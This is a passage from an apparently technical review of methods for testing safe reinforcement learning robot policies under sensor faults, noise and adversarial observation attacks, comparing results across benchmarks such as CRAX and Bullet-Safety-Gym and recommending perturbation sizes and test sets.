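The CRAX results partly support the idea that speed limits are too simple to separate safe algorithms, since a policy only has to move just below the limit. On the hardest level of Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, PPO-Cost and P3O all met the cost threshold with similar rewards, between 844 and 903. But FOCOPS earned only 79, and CRPO earned 2,846, more than three times the reward of any of those four, with a cost of 36.3, which was 11 above the threshold.

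The four algorithms with similar results therefore more likely learned a similarly poor way of walking than reached a ceiling set by the speed limit. If so, their near-tie is not evidence that they handle constraints equally well.

Noise might reduce this particular pitfall. The rewards of those four policies were within 7% of each other, but their costs ranged from 1.5 to 19.7, so some probably kept further below the speed limit than others. Sensor errors would tend to expose that difference, and logging clean speeds would show it directly, as with Car-Run. An evaluator should also include at least one task of another kind.

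### Navigation tasks

In the Goal task of *Safety-Gymnasium*, the goal moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it. The Goal task in CRAX works the same way, with hazards scattered around the arena. A policy's cost in a single episode therefore depends partly on where the goals appear.

Tomilin and colleagues do not separate variation between layouts from variation between policies, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on the layout. Averages over many episodes can still be steady, and Point Goal was among the steadiest tasks in their study of training seeds. Costs in single episodes can vary much more. Tetteh and Fleming found that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit of 25 in 20.8% of Car-Reach episodes and exceeded 100 in 13.2%, so most episodes that broke the limit had more than four times the allowed cost.

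At a rate of 13.2%, the standard error for one policy is about 7.6 percentage points over 20 independent episodes and about 2.4 over 200. Noise probably makes the problem worse, because a false reading does most harm close to a hazard, and some layouts bring the robot near hazards more often than others. Running every policy at every noise level on the same list of starting layouts removes some of this variation, but not all, because a robot that reaches its goals faster also encounters more goals.

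A navigation task can also be too hard. In the hardest version of Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, a racecar must pass seven goals on a walled track with 200 barriers. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated 20 training runs for a total of 1,000 episodes, and no car reached even the first goal. Cars that hardly moved hit fewer barriers, and across six groups of runs, average cost had a correlation of 0.991 with progress along the track. Two groups with high costs account for much of that correlation, which was weaker among the other four.

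On such a task, noise could lower the cost by keeping the car from making steady progress, and the policy would look safer in the results table. Reporting progress next to cost would reveal this. Tasks that policies can't do with exact sensors are better left out of a noise comparison.

### Episodes that end early

For robots that can fall over, such as the humanoid and the two-legged walker, CRAX ends the episode when the torso leaves a set range of heights or angles. Tomilin and colleagues say this follows the standard MuJoCo convention. Episodes with HalfCheetah, a planar runner, and Reacher, a two-jointed arm, always run to the time limit. For the point robot, the height check is only a safeguard in case the physics throws it off the ground.

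A robot that falls early has fewer steps in which to accumulate cost, so a policy that makes it fall can appear safe. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS had a reward of 228 and a cost of 3.1, while PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 2,443 and a cost of 12.0. The FOCOPS humanoid may have fallen almost at once or stood nearly still, but readers can't tell which because the published results don't include episode lengths.

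When a fall ends an episode early, the robot has less time to accumulate safety costs and can appear safer than it is. Noise makes this worse because it is likely to make walking robots fall sooner. CRAX partly corrects for this in the Pathway task by adding a cost for falling, but in other walking tasks a fall may add no cost. Evaluators should at least record episode length and the share of episodes that end in a fall. They could also include tasks that always run to the time limit.

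### Readings on different scales

A policy's observations can combine readings from quite different sensors. The point robot in CRAX receives 62 numbers, which include its own motion, lidar readings of the surroundings and a compass bearing. The humanoid receives 376, including the inertia of its body parts and the forces in its joints. Adding the same amount of noise to every number causes a small error for some sensors and a large one for others.

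An error of 0.3 in a speed reading, equal to the standard deviation that Gu and colleagues used, is about 11% of the ant's speed limit on CRAX's easiest level (2.62 metres per second). It is 81% of the limit on the hardest level for Hopper, a one-legged robot (0.37 metres per second). If a compass gives the direction of a goal as a point on a circle of radius 1, an error of 0.3 at right angles to that direction turns it by about 17 degrees.

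Differences in sensor range matter little without noise, because a policy can learn to use exact readings on any scale. Under noise, an algorithm might seem robust only because its policy relies on the sensors that the noise barely affects. Evaluators can list the sensor groups with their typical ranges, scale the noise to each group, and test the groups separately.

PPO-Sauté's observation includes the remaining cost allowance, which isn't a sensor reading, so the evaluator has to decide whether the noise wrapper should perturb it. If the wrapper leaves it exact, PPO-Sauté has a correct count of its violations at test time, which no other algorithm in the comparison has. If the wrapper perturbs it, PPO-Sauté is subject to an error that the others can't have. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to state which one was made.

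### Tasks that share a name

Tasks with the same name may differ between suites. *Safety-Gymnasium* kept the point and car robots of Safety Gym but changed their parameters to reduce oscillation. Tomilin and colleagues made their Goal and Push tasks harder than the originals, with more goals and denser hazards, because a faster simulator allows longer training. They warn that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. Even within Bullet-Safety-Gym, Gronauer ran the Circle task for 500 steps with a threshold of 25, while Liu and colleagues ran it for 300 steps with a threshold of 5.

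Tasks can be matched more closely across benchmarks with some work. Tomilin and colleagues compared their CRAX version of Ant Velocity with the Safety-Gymnasium version, using the same speed limit, cost threshold and episode length. In both, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000, with a cost that fluctuated around 25. It took about 1.0 million steps to reach that level in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues do not claim that the versions are equivalent step for step, because the physics engines handle contact differently and the PPO implementations also differ.

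Default settings can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. PPO has a *clip* setting, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. On the easiest Push task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 25.3 with the CRAX default clip of 0.3, while FOCOPS, which has no clip setting, earned 50.3. With a clip of 0.2, the value in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 74.7, and its cost changed by no more than about 0.5. These figures average only three seeds, but the gap between the two settings is very large. This sensitivity also weakens the main CRAX comparison, since some of the wins may depend on defaults that the developers of Brax, an earlier simulator, had tuned for walking without constraints.

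Studies that add noise to observations can also differ in whether they add it before or after rescaling the readings. CRAX rescales each reading by its running mean and standard deviation before the policy receives it, as do Tetteh and Fleming. If a reading has a standard deviation of 5 during training, noise of 0.3 added before rescaling shrinks to 0.06. Noise of 0.3 added after rescaling is therefore five times as strong relative to the signal. The safest course is to run all algorithms in one version of one suite, publish the full configuration, and never compare a noisy score with a clean score from another paper.

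### Seeds that do not fix the starting state

Evaluators normally reuse a simulator seed so that a policy starts from the same state when tested with exact readings and then with noisy ones. Tetteh and Fleming report that Bullet-Safety-Gym does not reproduce its initial observation when given the same seed again, so they treated their Car-Reach episodes as unrelated random draws and ran 200 for each trained policy.

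Losing the pairing is expensive. If two conditions have the same variance $\sigma_C^2$ in episode cost, and their costs in matched episodes have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma_C^2(1 - \rho).$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, this variance is a quarter of its value for unmatched episodes, so an evaluator without matched starts would need four times as many episodes for the same precision.

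The fault may also affect the best evidence on noise so far. Liu and colleagues used Bullet-Safety-Gym and kept the simulator seeds the same across attacks. If their version had this fault, clean and perturbed episodes still began from different states. That couldn't explain a rise in cost from 0.16 to 184 on Car-Run, but it could matter for small changes, such as the rise from 4.47 to 4.9 on Ant-Circle under random noise.

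Noise can also break the pairing in a simulator that handles seeds correctly. If the noise wrapper and the simulator share a random number generator, drawing each noise value advances the generator and changes later goals or layouts. The wrapper needs its own separately seeded generator.

Before any noise test, an evaluator should reset the simulator twice with the same seed and compare the first observations. If they differ, saving the full simulator state and restoring it for each policy would let every policy start from the same state, where the simulator allows it. Repeating whole episodes is also worthwhile. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming found that the traffic could change at each reset even when the map did not, and that a reused simulator carried over some state between episodes. After they fixed the traffic and created a new simulator for every episode, five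 repeated episodes gave identical rewards, costs and lengths.

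## Which kinds of perturbation should be tested?

The choice of which errors to add to the observations depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate how often, on average, a robot will break its safety rule in ordinary use, the evaluator needs errors that resemble those of real sensors. Checking whether any error below a given size can make the robot unsafe requires a search for the most harmful one.

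Let $C$ be the cost of an episode. A test with realistic errors estimates $\mathbb{E}_{P}[C]$, where $P$ is the distribution of errors expected in use. An attack searches for the perturbation within the bound $\epsilon$ that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[C]$. A successful attack proves that a failure exists within the bound, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better search might have found one.

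Sensor faults and perception failures, drawn at random, answer the question about average reliability. Worst-case perturbations answer the question about whether a failure exists.

### Sensor faults

In the table, $x_t$ is the correct value of one reading at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps.

| Fault | What the policy receives | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | $x_t + \eta_t$, with $\eta_t$ drawn afresh each step | Electronic jitter |
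| Constant bias | $x_t + b$ | Poor calibration |
| Drift | $x_t + b\,t/(T-1)$ | Wear or warming |
| Delay | $x_{t-k}$ | Slow processing |
| Dropout | A fill value, with probability $p$ | Lost messages |
| Stuck reading | The same old value for $k$ steps | A frozen sensor |

Most of these are easy to add. The simulated control tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) already have settings for delays, Gaussian noise, dropped values and stuck values. The user sets the probability that each reading drops out or sticks, and how many steps it stays stuck.

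The same fault name can mean different things in different papers. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset, while *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) uses it for an error that grows linearly or quadratically with time. An evaluator should therefore publish each fault's formula as well as its name.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* is a benchmark for models that estimate one quantity from other sensors. It corrupts one sensor's readings at a time, so testers can trace errors to a particular sensor. This design also suits safe reinforcement learning, although real faults can affect several sensors at once. However, the benchmark tests predictions from recorded data, so it can't measure how a wrong reading in a control task changes the robot's action and therefore its next state.

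When a policy uses sensor readings to correct its actions, a constant bias is more dangerous than independent noise of the same size. Suppose a car has a speed limit of 1.5 and its policy adjusts the throttle to keep the speed reading at 1.47. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, the car settles at a true speed of 1.52 and exceeds the limit at almost every step. If the error instead varies independently between −0.05 and 0.05, it pushes the speed up on some steps and down on others, and the car's inertia smooths out most of the difference. A bias in the other direction would only slow the car down, so the evaluator has to test both signs.

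A fixed error bound describes delay and dropout poorly. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the position reading is off by 15 centimetres for a car moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second but correct for a stationary car. The effect of dropout depends on the value that replaces the lost reading. If a wrapper fills in a lost position reading with zero in the Circle task, the policy receives a position in the middle of the safe zone. Repeating the last good value is a different test, and probably a milder one for short gaps.

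### Errors linked over time

A vision system that mistakes a shadow for the edge of a road will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. Independent noise can't represent this kind of perception failure. A simple substitute is

$$p_t = \beta\, p_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;\eta_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ sets how long errors last. If the first error also has standard deviation $\sigma$, so does every later one, whatever the value of $\beta$, which allows a fair comparison with independent noise. At $\beta = 0$, the average error over 100 steps has a standard deviation of $0.10\sigma$. At $\beta = 0.9$, it is about $0.41\sigma$, so a robot that relies on errors cancelling out is much worse off.

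An adversary can also choose linked errors. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit to the usual bound:

$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar{\epsilon}.$$

They mostly set $\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon/5$, so an error needs ten steps to swing from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. They limit the change per step because an ordinary adversary may switch a strong wind from one side to the opposite side in a single step, which real wind doesn't do. Their experiments measure reward but not safety cost.

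Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, bring linked errors to safe reinforcement learning. In their version, the permitted change grows during the episode:

$$\bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Under this definition, the second limit has no effect once $\bar{\epsilon}_t$ reaches $2\epsilon$, because two errors that are each no larger than $\epsilon$ can never differ by more than $2\epsilon$. If $\bar{\epsilon}_t$ starts at $\epsilon/5$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and errors of full size, this takes 18 steps. For the rest of a 300-step episode, the attacker is as free as an ordinary one. An evaluator who wants errors to stay linked should keep $\bar{\epsilon}$ fixed, as Liang and colleagues do.

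### Attacks that change the action

The maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attacks need critics, whereas the older *maximum-action-difference* attack (MAD) needs only the policy. It looks for the reading that changes the policy's behaviour the most:

$$\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B^{\epsilon}(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big].$$

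$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policies of Liu and colleagues draw each action from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_i$ depends on the reading and whose variance $v_i$ doesn't. The divergence then reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(\tilde{s}) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2}{v_i},$$

so the attack moves the average action as far as it can, relative to the policy's own randomness. The divergence is zero and flat at the true state, so a search that followed the gradient from there would never start. Liu and colleagues add a little random noise to each search step to get it moving.

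MAD ignores the direction of the change. Turning sharply away from a hazard counts as much as turning sharply towards it. Liu and colleagues therefore also test an adaptive version (AMAD), which acts only where the expected future cost $V_c(s)$ is high:

$$\nu_{\text{AMAD}}(s) = \begin{cases} \nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) & \text{if } V_c(s) \ge \xi, \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cutoff $\xi$ is set so that the attack perturbs the riskiest tenth of the states in a batch. This needs a cost critic as well as the policy.

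In Liu and colleagues' tests of policies trained with exact sensors, AMAD caused more cost than MAD on three of the six tasks (Car-Run, Car-Circle and, barely, Ant-Circle) and less on the other three. On Drone-Run, MAD caused a mean cost of 48.3 and AMAD only 1.8. These results don't generally support their description of AMAD as the more effective of the two at raising cost.

### Why no single attack is enough

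The table gives mean costs per episode from Liu and colleagues. "Exact" and "noisy" describe the sensors during training, and the noise was random.

| Task and training | Clean | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, exact | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Ant-Run, exact | 1.30 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Drone-Circle, exact | 4.55 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
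| Drone-Run, noisy | 0.00 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 31.4 | 0.04 | 33.3 |
| Car-Circle, noisy | 0.06 | 2.1 | 103.5 | 41.9 | 70.9 | 95.2 |

The Drone-Run policy trained with noise shows most clearly why testing one attack is not enough. Under the maximum-cost attack, its mean cost was 0.04, compared with 79.0 for the policy trained with exact sensors. An evaluator who ran only that attack would conclude that training with random noise had made the policy robust, but with the same $\epsilon$, its mean cost was 31 under the adaptive attack and 33 under the maximum-reward attack.

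The low figure shows again that the maximum-cost attack can miss the true worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that, against a fixed policy, some deterministic rule for turning true states into false readings does at least as much damage as any random one. Remembering the past doesn't help an ideal attacker either, because a memoryless policy and its simulator together form an ordinary Markov problem. Strictly, this holds for discounted cost over an unlimited time, but that restriction can't explain gaps this large. An ideal attack would therefore do at least as much harm as any drift, stuck reading or linked error within $\epsilon$, though actual attacks often do much less.

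Attacks often fail by slowing the robot down. In the Run tasks, a slower robot earns less reward but also breaks the speed limit less often. In Car-Run, MAD reduced reward from 561 to 501 and cost from 0.16 to 0.04, while random noise raised cost to 16.7. The maximum-cost attack reduced the reward of the noise-trained Drone-Run policy by more than a fifth, so it probably slowed the drone as well.

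An attack that lowers reward can also raise cost. On Drone-Circle, MAD cut reward from 707 to 265 and raised cost from 4.55 to 42. Whether such an attack is harmless depends on what the robot does when it performs badly. A car that slows down or stops in a safe place incurs no cost, but a drone that loses control may drift out of bounds.

Linked errors give an equally mixed picture. Xu and colleagues tested policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian and exact sensors on four tasks, with ten seeds and 50 episodes. These are the mean costs:

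| Task | Clean | Random | MAD | MC | Linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.78 | 7.16 | 20.8 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| Ball-Run | 4.55 | 5.20 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 241.5 |
| Car-Circle | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 54.5 | 0.2 | 282.0 | 30.8 |

The linked attack did far more damage than the maximum-cost attack on Ball-Run and far less on both car tasks. On Car-Run it did less damage than random noise, although Xu and colleagues call it a worst-case attack. This may be because its objective combines lowering reward with raising cost and gives reward the larger weight. The car's reward fell from 814 to 684, so the attack probably slowed the car down.

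Because the objective differs, the comparison also can't show what linking the errors contributes. An experimenter would have to run the same attack with and without the limit on changes between steps to measure that.

The Ball-Run figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Three of the costs that Xu and colleagues report (4.55 ± 6.58, 1.56 ± 1.41 and 2.73 ± 5.27) exactly match figures that Liu and colleagues had published for other robots. This is unlikely to be chance, though it could be due to a simple error in preparing the tables.

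### Attacks without access to the policy

All these attacks use the policy's network or its critics, which an outsider wouldn't have. To test how much that matters, Fan and colleagues compared their attack, built from recorded demonstrations, with random perturbations in five simulated tasks at three perturbation sizes each. Their attack caused more cost than every kind of random perturbation in 12 of the 15 conditions, and in 7 of those it also caused more cost than both critic-based attacks.

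The three exceptions were all in Run tasks, at the smallest size for the car and the two smaller sizes for the drone. With $\epsilon = 0.10$ on Drone-Run, the attack caused a mean cost of 65.6, while uniform random noise, tested over fewer episodes, caused 128.8. Tests of attacks therefore also need random noise as a control. This comparison attacked only one policy per task, so the count of 12 might change with other training seeds.

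Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Its policy received 130 numbers, consisting of a compressed camera image, the forward speed and the turning rate. The attack altered these numbers directly, so it represents tampering with the robot's perception software and provides little evidence of what someone could do by putting objects in front of the camera.

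The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments under attack, in none of 5 under uniform random noise with the same bound, and in none of 20 without perturbation. Five segments are too few to rule out an exit rate of 40% under noise, but the difference from the attack is clear. If both kinds of perturbation were equally likely to cause an exit, the chance that the seven segments without an exit would include all five noise segments would be about 1 in 2,000. These results come from a single policy on a single track.

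Attacks with more access to the policy didn't always do more damage. One that used the policy's own cost critic made the robot leave the track in only 3 of 10 segments, mainly because the attack reduced the throttle. But access made a large difference to an action-difference attack. With the policy's gradients, this attack made the robot leave the track in 5 of 5 segments, with a mean cost of 83.9%. With a substitute for the policy, it did so in 4 of 10 segments, with a mean cost of 34.7%. Cost is the share of steps that broke a speed or turning limit or that the robot never drove because it had left the track.

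### Are worst cases too unrealistic to matter?

Sensor errors are not adversarial. Liang and colleagues argue that protecting a policy against impossible perturbations can make it too cautious. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, add that a hard bound describes Gaussian noise poorly, because such noise has no maximum size. This mismatch matters more as the number of readings grows. With independent noise on 62 readings, as for the point robot in CRAX, at least one error exceeds three standard deviations on about 15% of steps.

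Nakanishi and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the adversary stays close to a known noise distribution $p$. In one version, it picks the false reading $\tilde{s}$ with probability proportional to

$$p(\tilde{s} \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}[Q_r(s,a)]/\alpha\big).$$

One method draws several readings from the ordinary noise and favours those that lead to low reward. A large $\alpha$ gives something close to random noise, and a small $\alpha$ gives the worst of the draws. A safety test would replace $-Q_r$ with $+Q_c$, where $Q_c$ is the cost critic, to favour readings that lead to high cost.

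This makes each reading plausible on its own, but an adversary that takes the worst of ten draws at each of 300 steps produces a run of bad draws that ordinary noise would essentially never produce. The objection therefore applies to this compromise too, though less strongly.

The main reply is that random noise can miss failures and running more episodes hardly helps. Suppose the steering responds equally to $n$ readings, each with an error of at most $\epsilon$. Uniform random errors mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose errors that all push the steering the same way. The attacker's effect on the steering is then $\sqrt{3n}$ times the standard deviation of the random effect. For the 130 numbers the wheeled robot received, this ratio is almost 20. If the policy relies on a single reading, the ratio is only about 1.7, and random noise comes much closer to the worst case.

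A real fault can also push readings in one direction for a long time, as the speed sensor that reads slightly low does, and may do much the same harm as an attack. An evaluator can check this by averaging the attack's error in each reading over an episode, then applying that average as a constant bias. If the cost stays high, an ordinary calibration error is enough to cause the failure, and the objection no longer applies. If the cost disappears, the failure depends on precise timing and probably matters mainly where someone might tamper with the system.

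On balance, worst-case costs poorly predict how a robot will perform in normal use, so evaluators shouldn't rank algorithms for that use by them alone. But low cost under random noise doesn't show that a policy is safe for all errors up to $\epsilon$.

A certified bound gives an upper limit on the worst expected cost, whereas an attack gives only a lower limit. If the bound is tight enough to fall below the threshold $d$, no attack within $\epsilon$ can push the expected cost over $d$, and there is no need to search for one. Existing methods can compute a range that contains every action a network could choose for any reading within $\epsilon$ of a given state. This guarantee covers only a single step, and Xu and colleagues point out that an action that looks safe now can still lead to a vulnerable state later. Extending the guarantee to a whole episode also requires bounds on how the robot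 moves, and the bound on episode cost by Liu and colleagues is far too loose to use. Even a tight certificate would not cover errors larger than $\epsilon$, including many delays and dropouts, and it would not estimate the average cost in normal use.

### A minimum set of tests

The following tests, along with clean evaluation, cover both questions at a reasonable price.

1. Independent noise on all readings at once.
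2. Constant bias on each group of sensors separately, in both directions.
3. A stuck reading in each group of sensors, and a delay of all readings.
4. Random noise whose errors persist over time.
5. The action-difference, maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, plus random errors of exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in each reading as a control.

The adaptive action-difference attack is optional because, in Liu and colleagues' tables, it never caused a higher cost than every other attack on the same policy. The evaluator should report every attack's results for every policy and use the highest cost as the estimate of the worst case. Picking the highest of several noisy averages slightly overestimates that cost, so the evaluator should rerun the attack that produced it on fresh episodes.

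For five groups of sensors, this comes to 23 conditions, including clean evaluation. Running each of five policies for 50 episodes of 300 steps in every condition takes about 1.7 million steps. Liu and colleagues trained each of their Car-Circle policies on 100 batches of 40,000 steps, which is 20 million steps for five policies. The tests therefore take little simulator time compared with training, though the attacks also need many gradient calculations at every step.

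A claim that a policy is safe for all errors up to $\epsilon$ needs a stronger test, in which the attacker is a reinforcement learning agent. Its action is the false reading, and its reward is the cost the robot incurs. Unlike the critic-based shortcuts, it learns to plan for the errors it will introduce later. Nakanishi and colleagues recount that policies that earlier researchers had made robust to simpler attacks were not robust enough against attackers trained this way. The evaluator has to train a new attacker for each policy, so this may take as much computation as training the policies.

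Fan and colleagues compare attacks by whether they use the policy's gradients, its critics, extra queries to the policy, a description of the safety rule, recorded demonstrations, or practice in the task's simulator. An evaluator should report these details with every attack result, along with the number of search steps. If the attack uses critics, the evaluator should also report whether they came from the policy's own training or whether the evaluator trained them afterwards.

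The statement should also cover any component between the policy and the robot. In the driving task of Fan and colleagues, a filter limits the car's speed after the policy chooses an action, but the search for action-difference attacks did not include this filter. A low cost in that task might therefore be due to the filter, so the evaluator should repeat the attack with the filter included in the search before attributing the low cost to the policy.

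## How large should the perturbation be?

Papers often give the size of a perturbation only as a number, such as 0.05. A perturbation of that size can be too small to matter or large enough to stop the robot from doing its task, depending on the units, the distribution of the errors and the number of readings they affect.

### What 0.05 is a fraction of

Fan and colleagues add errors to the raw readings before the policy rescales them. Raw readings differ in size between simulators, so they had to choose separate bounds: up to 0.20 on three Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, up to 0.05 on Drone-Circle, and 0.003 to 0.007 in MetaDrive. The smaller bounds in MetaDrive don't make the test gentler.

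*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. The procedure scales the noise to each sensor's range (its highest possible reading minus its lowest). Another option is to add the noise after the policy has divided each reading by that sensor's standard deviation in training.

Suppose a robot has a lidar reading between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a velocity reading between −15 and 15 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5. An error of 0.05 then has these sizes:

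| 0.05 applies to | Lidar error | Velocity error (m/s) | Lidar error at the network | Velocity error at the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw reading | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| The normalised reading | 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The sensor's range | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A perturbation of 0.05 produces a velocity error thirty times as large when it is a fraction of the range as when it applies to the raw reading. The relative sizes of the sensor errors also change. With raw errors, the network receives a lidar error twenty times as large as the velocity error, so the test mostly measures the effect of lidar noise.

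All three conventions can cause problems. An error set in raw units can become enormous after normalisation if the reading hardly varied in training. If a wheeled robot's vertical speed had a standard deviation of 0.001, a raw error of 0.05 reaches the network as 50 standard deviations, unless the code caps normalised readings. Errors added after normalisation depend on the policy, since a policy that drove faster in training probably saw a wider spread of speeds and would receive larger speed errors in raw units. Errors scaled to a reading's range require limits, which many simulators don't declare for speeds and forces. Someone then has to choose the limits, and if they come from recorded data, one violent collision can widen the range.

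The simplest remedy is to fix a scale $s_i$ for each reading $i$ in physical units, use it for every policy, and set

$$\sigma_i = k\,s_i,$$

where $k$ is the single number that the evaluator varies. With the list of scales published next to $k$, a reader can work out the error in metres or radians.

Unclear units can make results hard to interpret even within one paper. GS and colleagues tested a TRPO-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal, Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with the point robot. Uniform noise of 0.05 on the observations cut its mean reward from 21.7 to 3.6, while an adversarial attack with a bound of 0.06 left the reward at 21.9. If both numbers were in the same units, the attacker could have done as much damage as the noise by adding the same random noise. The units therefore probably differ, but they don't give a formula for either perturbation.

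### How large is a whole set of errors?

A *norm* measures the size of a list of errors with one number. The maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, is the size of the largest error. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. In the attacks of Liu and colleagues, $\epsilon$ bounds the maximum norm.

The choice matters more as the number of readings grows. With 60 readings, about as many as the point robot in CRAX receives, the common perturbations compare as follows:

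| Perturbation | Standard deviation per reading | Typical Euclidean length | Largest possible single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.39 | No limit |
| Uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Exactly −0.05 or 0.05, at random | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Random direction, Euclidean length 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 60 observation components has a typical length of $0.05\sqrt{60} \approx 0.39$. Uniform noise with a bound of 0.05 has a standard deviation of $0.05/\sqrt{3}$, so its typical length is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. With Gaussian noise, the largest of the 60 errors is about 0.13 on a typical step. Over an episode of 300 steps, the largest error is about 0.21, or four times the nominal size.

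A Euclidean bound of 0.05 is far stricter than a maximum-norm bound of 0.05, but an attacker can still put the whole perturbation on one sensor. For sensor errors, a separate limit on each reading usually makes more sense because sensors differ in accuracy. Readings must also be scaled before taking a Euclidean norm, which sums their squares, because they can have different units, such as metres and radians per second.

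Attacks tend to push many readings to the limit, which makes the perturbation longer than uniform noise with the same bound. A fair random control should therefore match the attack's length as well as its bound. Fan and colleagues made this comparison on their wheeled robot with a bound of 0.2. Their attack, which used the policy's own gradients in this test, made the robot leave the track in all 9 segments. Under random perturbations, including some that matched the attack in both bound and length, the robot stayed on the track in all 9. Since the matched perturbations were the same size as the attack, the direction of the errors caused the failures in that test.

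### Does Gaussian noise do more harm than uniform noise?

GS and colleagues tested a PPO policy on PointGoal with noise added to both observations and actions. An episode failed if the robot didn't reach the goal or its total cost exceeded 100. The policy failed in 47.9% of episodes under Gaussian noise of 0.10 and in 32.2% under uniform noise of 0.10. They ran 10,000 episodes in each condition, so the gap isn't due to chance for this policy.

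The paper describes these results as "matched", but the two kinds of noise share only the nominal level of 0.10. The paper doesn't report that they have the same variance. If 0.10 is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the bound of the uniform noise, the uniform noise has a standard deviation of only 0.058.

The appendix allows a check, because it also reports noise on the observations alone. Action noise made almost no difference anyway: at 0.10, with exact observations, PPO failed in 10.4% of episodes, compared with 10.6% without any noise. The failure rates with observation noise alone were:

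| Algorithm | No noise | Gaussian 0.05 | Uniform 0.10 | Gaussian 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 45.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.8% | 57.5% | 64.0% | 78.6% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 26.3% | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.9% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 67.4% |

For all four policies, uniform noise at 0.10 did slightly more harm than Gaussian noise at 0.05 and much less than Gaussian noise at 0.10. This is roughly what we should expect, because uniform noise at 0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.058. For PPO, a straight line between the two Gaussian results predicts a failure rate of 31.6% at 0.058, and the measured rate was 31.8%. The prediction is also close for TRPO but 3 to 5 percentage points too low for the two Lagrangian policies.

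So the two kinds of noise almost certainly had different variances, and most of the gap comes from the size of the noise rather than its shape. This makes sense for a neural network because its first layer takes weighted sums of the readings, and a sum of many small independent errors is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each error. The shape could matter more for a policy that relies on one or two readings, where there are no other errors to cancel a single very large one.

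To match the variances, an evaluator can set $\sigma = \epsilon/\sqrt{3}$ for the Gaussian noise. The same mismatch can easily arise in *Robust Gymnasium*, where Gu and colleagues define uniform noise by its lowest and highest values. A user who enters 0.3 as the Gaussian standard deviation and ±0.3 as the uniform limits gets uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.17.

### Anchoring the size to something real

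If the claim is about a particular robot, its sensors' data sheets are the natural starting point. Their figures need some conversion, because one manufacturer may give accuracy as a standard deviation, another as a maximum error and a third as a percentage of full scale. If the velocity sensor in the example is accurate to 0.5% of full scale, that is 0.15 metres per second, a tenth of the error in the last row of the first table. Data sheets often list bias separately from noise, and the evaluator should keep them separate too.

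Many policies read the output of an *estimator*, software that combines readings from several sensors into a position or a speed. Its errors can be smaller than those of any one sensor, or much larger when it fails to track the robot's position. The evaluator can record the estimates alongside a more accurate external measurement, such as motion capture, and use the differences to set the perturbation size. This is better evidence than a data sheet because it includes errors from every step before the policy, and the recordings also show how long errors last.

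Neither anchor works for a robot that exists only in a simulator. Safety Gym's lidar, for example, has separate channels for different kinds of object, so a hazard and a goal in the same direction appear in different readings. A physical laser scanner can't separate objects by kind, so no data sheet covers a sensor like this.

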